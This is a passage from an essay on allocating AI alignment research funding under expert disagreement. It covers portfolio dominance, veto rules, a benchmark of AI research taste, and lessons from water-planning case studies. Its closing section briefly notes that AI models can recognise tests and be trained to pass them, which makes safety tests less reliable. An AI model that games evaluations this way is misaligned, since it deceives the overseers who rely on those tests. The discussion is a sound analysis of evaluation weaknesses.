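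- A project in all of them is worth funding now, because leaving it out would produce a dominated portfolio.
- A project in none of them is worth rejecting, because including it would produce a dominated portfolio.
- A project in some of them is where the disagreement matters, and the advisers can concentrate on it.

The sorting resembles an older method called Robust Portfolio Modeling, which Liesiö and colleagues published in 2007 and 2008. It applies when the planner is unsure of the projects' scores and of how much weight each goal deserves. Baker and colleagues apply a similar idea to conflicting probabilities.

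In the invented example, suppose the funder can make up to two grants, each of half the budget, and leave the rest unspent. No line of work can use more than one grant. Adviser 1 puts both *u* and *w* (how far the tests mislead) at 0.2. Adviser 2 also puts *w* at 0.2 but puts *u* at 0.7. The table gives the reduction in risk that each adviser expects.

| Portfolio (invented example) | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Dominated? |
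|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and training methods | 2.5 | 0 | Yes, by training methods and tests |
| Theory and tests | 1.7 | 1.7 | No |
| Training methods and tests | 3.2 | 0.7 | No |
| Theory, half unspent | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes, by theory and tests |
| Training methods, half unspent | 2 | −0.5 | Yes, by training methods and tests |
| Tests, half unspent | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes, by theory and tests |

Both surviving portfolios spend half the money on tests, so the funder can pay for those immediately. Neither leaves any money unspent. The advisers only need to settle whether the other half should go to theory or training methods, which depends on whether *u* is above or below 0.5.

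A third adviser agrees with the first about *u* but thinks that tests are badly misleading and puts *w* at 0.8. This adviser expects theory and training methods together to lower the risk by 2.5, training methods and tests to lower it by 0.8, and theory and tests to raise it by 0.7. All three combinations now survive, and no line of work appears in all of them. If one adviser's view means that a combination no longer dominates another, adding more advisers cannot restore that dominance. A larger panel can therefore shorten the lists of certain choices and certain rejections but never lengthen them, and one person with extreme views can empty both.

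The method also doesn't rule out harmful portfolios. The combination of theory and tests remains an option because the second adviser likes it best, although the third thinks it would make the world more dangerous. A funder with a limit on harm would have to apply it separately, as when minimizing regret.

### The energy research case

Baker and colleagues tried the method on government spending on clean energy research. Experts disagreed about how much the cost of each technology would fall with more research, and earlier studies had made conflicting recommendations. Baker and others had also found in earlier work that the choice of rule for handling the disagreement could significantly change the best mix of research.

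The new study drew on three large projects, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Harvard and FEEM, an Italian research institute, that had interviewed experts over five years. The team combined the answers within each project to get three rival sets of probabilities for the future costs of five low-carbon technologies at three levels of research spending. With three spending levels for each of five technologies, there were 243 possible combinations. A computer model of the economy and the climate then calculated the cost of meeting a climate goal at each set of technology costs. The team measured success by both that cost and the cost of the research.

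As a proof of concept, the method found individual investments that were robust to the three projects' disagreement, without anyone having to decide which project was right or choose a decision rule first. For each of the usual decision rules, the surviving portfolios always include at least one that is best under that rule, so people who prefer different rules can start from the same list. *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree* (2022) extended the approach to several models of the economy and the climate, treating each model as another belief under which a portfolio had to perform well.

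An alignment funder would face a harder problem. More research on solar panels is unlikely to make them more expensive, so energy experts argue mainly about how much funding helps. Alignment experts also argue about whether it helps at all, and such disputes leave more portfolios undominated. Alignment funders disagree about values too, which Baker and colleagues left out of their analysis, partly because including such disagreement could leave too many portfolios undominated for the advice to be useful.

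SFF may already collect much of the information this method needs. Its recommenders estimate the value of each additional dollar to each project. They don't need a common unit, because dominance only compares portfolios within one person's ratings. The fund could ask them to record negative values for projects they think are harmful, then list the grants that appear in every undominated portfolio. Trying this would take little extra work. It would miss interactions between projects unless recommenders also rated combinations, and a recommender who had studied only a quarter of the applications could supply only some of the ratings.

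### How good the judgments are

Every way of combining opinions depends on how good the opinions are. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well AI models choose between competing safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' choices on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and an estimated 77 percent for humans.

The human figure is close to the 80 percent accuracy assumed above, but it measures how often people agreed with experts about which of two proposals was better. The experts could be wrong, and the comparison doesn't show whether either proposal would do harm. If funders misjudged harmful projects 23 percent of the time, there would be a 73 percent chance that at least one of five funders deciding independently would fund a given harmful project. With a 40 percent error rate, the chance would be 92 percent.

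With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The score below chance could be luck, since random guessing would score below 45 percent about one time in six. Still, the newer models showed no sign of improvement, even though AI agents beat experienced researchers that same year at reducing measurable alignment failures. Those agents could score each idea quickly, which nobody can do for a research proposal.

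Funders should be wary of using current models to replace human evaluators or break ties between them. Models already influence human judgments in less obvious ways. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, recommenders in the 2026 round often worked from AI summaries because the applications were so long. If a summary leaves out a project's possible spillover, every recommender who relies on it could miss the same danger, and a second human opinion would then add little protection.

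Human evaluators have limitations too. According to the same post, most recommenders were new to the job, received little training and by default lacked information that professional grantmakers have. Its author still guessed that the fund's choices achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Nobody has a record of which past grants raised or lowered the risk from AI, so a funder can't give more weight to evaluators who have been right before.

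### What a veto costs

Giving every funder a veto would prevent the unilateralist's curse, but it would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic funder would then decide. The table shows how often five funders would back a harmful project, and how often they would back a good one, if each funder judges either kind correctly 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent.

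| Approvals needed from five funders | Harmful project funded | Good project funded |
|---|---|---|
| One (anyone can fund alone) | 67% | over 99.9% |
| Two | 26% | 99% |
| Three (a majority) | 6% | 94% |
| Four (two objections block it) | 0.7% | 74% |
| Five (anyone can veto) | 0.03% | 33% |

Giving every evaluator a veto blocks two-thirds of the good projects. Requiring two objections instead of one blocks only about a quarter of them and still stops more than 99 percent of the harmful ones.

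The best rule depends on how bad funding a harmful project is compared with missing a good one. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, a majority vote is the best of the five rules when the two mistakes are about equally bad. Once funding a harmful project is more than 4 times as bad as missing a good one, requiring four approvals is better. Giving every evaluator a veto is best only when it is more than 64 times as bad. If good proposals are four times as common as harmful ones, these thresholds rise to 16 and 256.

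Ratios that high are hard to justify for most alignment research, because rejecting a good project also leaves the risk of catastrophe higher than it could have been. In the invented example, training methods could raise the risk by at most 4 and lower it by as much as 6. The ratio is higher if applicants can reapply next year, since blocking a project then only delays it, whereas a published method can't be withdrawn. Even so, a funder would need to expect extraordinary damage before letting one objection block a project.

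Individual vetoes block more good projects as panels grow. On a panel of nine, the size of SFF's, letting any member veto a project would block 87 percent of good projects if every member voted and was right 80 percent of the time. SFC was wise not to give panel members vetoes, whatever its early messages suggested.

Vetoes block fewer good projects if reviewers use them only when they are very sure. Suppose each of five reviewers independently objects to 5 percent of good projects and half of harmful ones. If one objection is enough to reject a project, the panel rejects 23 percent of the good projects and approves 3 percent of the harmful ones. A funder could encourage reviewers to save vetoes for when they are very sure by limiting each reviewer to one or two a round, or by allowing vetoes only for a specific danger, such as a method that would clearly make models more capable.

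Delay and secrecy make vetoes more harmful. In May 2026 hundreds of academics were still waiting to hear whether they had won grants from one of the Australian Research Council's main schemes, six months after a committee had chosen the projects. The responsible minister had blocked some grants and declined to explain why, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant vetoes add to delays and confusion for Australian research* (2026). Researchers whose projects nobody objected to can also lose months, and those whose projects were blocked don't know what to change.

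An alignment funder could require a veto to come with written reasons and a deadline, and let the applicant answer before the decision becomes final. Evaluators will often object to one part of a project, and a smaller first grant or a review before publication may resolve the objection. A veto binds only the funder that allows it. An applicant whom SFF turns down can take the same proposal to a dozen other funders, so a warning about a seriously harmful project does little good unless those funders hear it too.

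## Whether these planning methods have improved decisions

A funder considering these methods would want to know whether they agree with one another, change what people decide, and lead to better results. Researchers have compared the methods' recommendations and surveyed managers who used them, but have hardly ever measured the results of the decisions.

### Whether the methods agree

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, used both Robust Decision Making and info-gap analysis to compare greenhouse gas emissions paths. In their model, warming might trigger abrupt climate change, and planners could learn about this risk over time. The two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations".

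Moshe Sniedovich, the critic of info-gap analysis, attacked a draft of the study in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). According to his review, the team compared four strategies in 2,662 futures, using a modified version of DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy. Any mistake in the model would have affected both methods, so their agreement is weak evidence that the recommendations were right.

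Hall and colleagues also wrote in the draft that neither method strictly ranks the options. Both summarize the trade-offs, but people have to judge them, so two teams could use the same method and recommend different policies. Sniedovich objected that with so few futures, the team could have checked all of them instead of searching outward from one estimate. A funder with a small, fast model could also check every future.

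Disagreement can be much larger when planners change their definition of a good plan. The table applies six rules to five portfolios from the invented example: theory, training methods, tests, and two mixes of theory and training methods (80/20 and 50/50).

| Rule (invented example) | Portfolio it selects |
|---|---|
| Best worst-case result | Theory |
| Smallest maximum regret | 80% theory, 20% training methods |
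| Smallest 90th-percentile regret | 50% theory, 50% training methods |
| Best average, if the expected values of *u* and *w* are 0.2 | Training methods |
| Info-gap from estimates of 0.2, if the portfolio must lower the risk by at least 2 | Training methods |
| Info-gap from the same estimates, if the portfolio must not raise the risk | Theory, tied with the 80/20 mix within the assumed range |

The share of the budget going to training methods ranges from 0% to 100%, although the projects are the same in every row. In water research, Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti in 2016, and Cameron McPhail and colleagues in 2018, similarly showed that the same plans can rank differently under different measures of robustness. In climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* finds that a rule designed to avoid regret favors faster emissions cuts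 than one that maximizes expected value.

A funder who says only that a portfolio is "robust" leaves out the most important detail, the decision rule used to choose it. It would help if funders settled on the rule before seeing which projects it would select, and reported what the main alternative rules would have selected.

### What the Inland Empire workshops changed

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, whose water plan RAND tested, also let RAND study how its decision-makers reacted. Participants in four workshops included agency managers, technical staff, local elected officials and community members. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the first three workshops, which compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and Robust Decision Making.

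The agency's plan looked quite different under each method. The traditional approach used four scenarios, which combined a wetter or drier climate with the agency meeting or missing its goals for recycling water and refilling its groundwater. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) reports no shortages in the wetter climate. In the drier one, shortages occurred in 19 percent of years if the agency met its goals and in 42 percent if it missed them.

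The probabilistic forecast was more reassuring. It put the plan's chance of a shortage at only 7 percent if the agency met its goals, according to *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher, Raucher and Kaatz, 2015), a collection of case studies from 13 water agencies. But the group rejected this approach early on because it didn't believe the probabilities.

In the Robust Decision Making analysis, the plan cost too much in 120 of 200 futures. This result isn't directly comparable to the 7 percent figure, because it measures high costs rather than shortages. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) also explains that the analysts included only futures in which precipitation declined.

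Participants rated two of the methods during the workshops, answering as follows:

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

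Scenario discovery was slightly more useful but much less clear. After the fourth workshop, which compared ways of presenting Robust Decision Making, 35 percent of participants said the consequences of bad climate change now seemed more serious, and 40 percent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely. Three-quarters had more confidence in the planners' ability to manage the effects.

Some of these changes may have been mistakes. Participants who inferred a higher likelihood from the number of failures misread the analysis, which left out the wetter futures. Others may have been responding to the underlying climate projections, in which winter precipitation was more likely to decrease than increase.

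The greater confidence is also hard to judge. It had some basis, because the analysis found ways to make the plan fail much less often, but participants had seen those improvements only in a computer model. The survey also had no comparison group, and the team that developed the analysis asked the questions. If a portfolio model raised alignment funders' confidence in the same way, that confidence could be false.

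### Whether the agency's decision changed

Accounts of what the agency did next are inconsistent. Lempert reports that the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in water efficiency in the near term and to monitor the results. Raucher and colleagues report that the agency expanded and sped up investments in reused water and groundwater desalination. But they also say it went back to traditional scenario planning because Robust Decision Making was harder and more expensive, and the extra analysis hadn't affected the final decision.

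These statements may be compatible. The traditional scenarios had already shown that meeting the recycling goals was important, and they supported investing in efficiency if the climate became drier. Robust Decision Making may have strengthened the case for acting sooner without changing the general direction.

The agency also had an unusually easy choice. RAND reports that the agency expected many local measures, including efficiency, to become cheaper than imported water. Acting early would therefore reduce both its costs and its exposure to drought, and almost any sensible method would have led to that choice. An alignment funder choosing between a safe project with a small benefit and a risky one with a large benefit has no option that is both safer and more beneficial.

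Richard Atwater, who ran the agency at the time, wasn't sure whether the results had increased support for the plan or whether people were responding to RAND's reputation and skill in leading the discussions. The agency found regular meetings with everyone involved the most useful part of the process. A fair test of the method would therefore need a second group with equally good discussion leaders and just as many meetings, but without the modeling.

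Other agencies changed what they paid attention to. California's Department of Water Resources tested different levels of population growth and land development under 21 climate scenarios and found that climate mattered most. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which supplies water to 26 local agencies, found that its plan was at risk of failing if climate change coincided with another problem, such as unexpectedly high demand, but that climate change alone would not make it fail. The largest single threat was losing local supplies.

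Metropolitan used these results to choose signposts. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes three simple scenarios that would require major changes in management or investment, and a proposed system for monitoring them. This benefit is clearer than the one reported in the Inland Empire survey, because the district learned what to watch for.

### Scenarios compared with forecasts

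A laboratory experiment can avoid some of the workshops' problems. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend how to manage a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. One group's software presented the future as scenarios, and the other's presented it as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often.

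The main reason seems to be that the scenario group paid more attention to the worst futures. The result is good evidence that presentation can change a decision, but the change is an improvement only if the worst futures deserved more attention. In the invented example, a funder who dwells on the worst case will switch from training methods to theory. Switching avoids raising the risk by 4 if *u* is 1, but gives up a further risk reduction of 3 if *u* is 0.2.

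Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on production planning, people given best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past sales figures chose production levels further from the optimum than people given only the sales figures. They seem to have focused on the scenario that fitted the latest figures and discounted the other. An alignment funder could make the same mistake after a surprising AI result by focusing on whichever scenario matched it.

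Most of this evidence comes from people who helped develop the methods. Lempert co-authored the Inland Empire workshop report, the fishery experiment and the comparison with info-gap analysis. He also co-authored Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, which evaluated scenario discovery through behavioral experiments and interviews with decision-makers. The workshop team did publish an unflattering result, that participants found scenario discovery hard to explain. The findings would still be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the methods replicated them.

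Other kinds of scenario planning also spread long before researchers tested them, so a planning method's popularity is poor evidence that it works. By 1981, 38 percent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning. Decades later, a literature search found only three experiments on whether it affected managers' judgment, all with students as subjects.

### Whether the decisions turned out better

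No published study appears to have compared long-term results between agencies that used these methods and similar agencies that did not. Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose 30 percent of ordinary water plans fail within 20 years, and Robust Decision Making cuts this to 20 percent. Researchers would need about 290 agencies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. They would also have to wait 20 years and make sure that the agencies using the method weren't simply richer or better run.

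One agency's experience can't settle whether these methods improve decisions, because results also depend on luck. An agency that prepares for drought and then gets ten wet years has spent money it didn't need to spend, but preparing may still have been wise. Favorable weather can also make a careless plan look excellent.

Researchers could have used California's severe drought of 2012 to 2016 to learn from the Inland Empire case, by estimating how large the shortages would have been under the original plan and comparing that estimate with the actual shortages. Raucher and colleagues, who published their case studies in the middle of the drought, describe what the agency chose but not whether the choice reduced shortages.

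Their study is still a useful review of practice, although they based it on interviews and did not intend it to represent all water agencies. Many interviewees found probabilities unhelpful for planning around climate change, and most of the reported lessons concern how easy a method was to use and what it revealed. Managers can reasonably care about both, but neither is evidence of fewer shortages or lower costs.

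Researchers have been slow to collect even basic information about how planners use these methods. In 2023, scientists were still preparing to survey how planners used scenarios in California's Delta, a center of the state's water system, and how those scenarios affected policy (Maven's Notebook, *Navigating the Unknown*, 2023).

Continued use of a method is indirect evidence that planners find it worthwhile. The Bureau of Reclamation used scenario discovery again for its new Colorado River rules, while British grid planners kept the regret rule for some decisions and dropped it for others. But an agency may keep a method because it makes decisions easier to defend in public, even if it doesn't improve them. A correct warning, like the Colorado study's, doesn't prove that planning improved either.

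An alignment funder could collect better evidence without waiting for a catastrophe. Before each analysis, grantmakers could write down what they would fund without it. Comparing their answers with the final portfolio would show whether the analysis changed anything. The funder could also choose at random which proposals get a full analysis. Two years later, independent reviewers who don't know which proposals were chosen could judge which grants had caused spillover or produced misleading tests. This could show whether the method helps a funder notice problems early, though it would not measure the effect on catastrophe risk.

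### What the analysis costs

The California Department of Water Resources found that Robust Decision Making took more money, setup time and technical skill than ordinary scenario planning. The work was so complex that the department had to start thinking about its 2018 analysis before releasing its 2015 plan.

Metropolitan had a head start because it had developed its own water simulation over the previous 25 years. Brandon Goshi, a manager there, said that starting from scratch would have taken a lot of money and been "incredibly labor intensive". Some of the district's decision-makers still worried that the method was too complicated to be useful.

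The Inland Empire agency had trouble with the results as well as the cost. Its decision-makers found the charts hard to read and needed a consultant to explain them. They also wanted a short list of threats to monitor. RAND's search of 200 futures had produced a list of three conditions that explained 70 percent of the high-cost cases: a large fall in precipitation, a strong effect of climate change on imported water, and less water soaking into the ground. But according to Raucher and colleagues, when the analysis grew to more than 2,000 combinations of assumptions and actions, it no longer produced a short list.

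This is a serious warning for alignment funders, who face at least as many unknowns. Adding more unknowns to a model makes it look more complete, but may leave the funder with dozens of ways a portfolio could fail and no idea which to check first. The results would be easier to use if funders started with a few unknowns and added others only if they could change the decision.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was for water agencies in 2015, because a simple portfolio model needs very little of it. AI agents can also write much of the code. Agreeing on what the model should contain will probably take longer, because it requires time from the same few experts who review grants and do the research.

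Suppose an analysis costs $300,000 in staff time and outside advice. That is about 0.2 percent of the Resolution grant but 15 percent of a $2 million grant. A funder could justify that expense for a very large grant or a yearly strategy, but not for most individual projects.

Raucher and colleagues point out that agencies can follow the basic principles of Robust Decision Making without extensive modeling. For a small grant, the funder could ask a supporter and a critic what conditions would make the project harmful, then calculate a break-even point by hand, which might take an afternoon. This would miss complicated interactions, but the Inland Empire agency's experience suggests that a simple method people understand may influence a decision as much as an elaborate one.

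### How alignment differs from water planning

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* reports that planners have used these methods most often in water planning. Several features of water planning make the methods easier to apply.

Water planners can test their models against measurements. The climate projections for Inland Empire combined 21 models and gave more weight to those that reproduced the past climate well. An agency can also run its water model on past years and compare the results with its own records. An alignment funder has no history of AI catastrophes, or of research that prevented them, to check a model against. It can test some parts of the model, such as how much a training method raises ability scores or how many planted faults a safety test misses, but it can't check whether the model combines those parts correctly to estimate the change in the risk of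 catastrophe.

Water supplies also tend to change slowly enough for planners to respond. In the Inland Empire analysis, the number of high-cost futures dropped from about 120 to 30 if the agency added efficiency measures and captured more storm water whenever its five-year average reserve fell too low. This required no extra action at the start. It worked because planners could see the reserve falling while the extra measures could still help. A funder can't expect a similar improvement if a project does most of its harm when it publishes its first result.

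In the model, the Inland Empire agency could also have avoided almost all the failures by immediately adopting every measure under consideration, even with no later changes. Engineers already knew how to recycle water and capture storm runoff, and could estimate what each would cost. Alignment funders, however, are often paying to find out whether a solution exists, so the best option may not be on their list yet.

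This kind of analysis can easily undervalue waiting. In the invented example, unspent money is worth nothing and theory always lowers the risk by 1. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that next year will bring a new project that lowers the risk by 3 in every future. If the funder waits, and funds theory if no such project appears, the average reduction is 1.8. Waiting is then better than funding theory now unless the delay shrinks that reduction by more than 0.8. A funder who expects powerful AI within a few years could reasonably think that it does.

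Finally, measuring a river doesn't change how it behaves, although people do respond to water planning, for example by building houses behind a levee. AI models, by contrast, can recognize tests, and developers can train a model until it passes. Applicants can also learn which results a funder rewards and design their projects to produce them. A measure can therefore become less informative because a funder relies on it.

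The invented example can include this effect. Suppose *w*, how far the tests mislead, is 0.25 when nobody relies on tests, and rises to 0.75 when the whole budget goes to them, because developers then train their models harder to pass. If *c* is the share of the budget spent on tests, *w* is 0.25 + 0.5*c*, and the tests' effect is

*c*(4 − 8*w*) = 2*c* − 4*c*²

A planner who treated *w* as fixed at 0.25 would expect spending the full budget on tests to lower the risk by 2, but it would raise the risk by 2. Tests lower the risk most, by 0.25, when they get a quarter of the budget, and they raise it when they get more than half. The planner can add this feedback to the model with one line of algebra, but would have to guess its strength, because nobody appears to have measured how quickly safety tests become less reliable as developers depend on them more.
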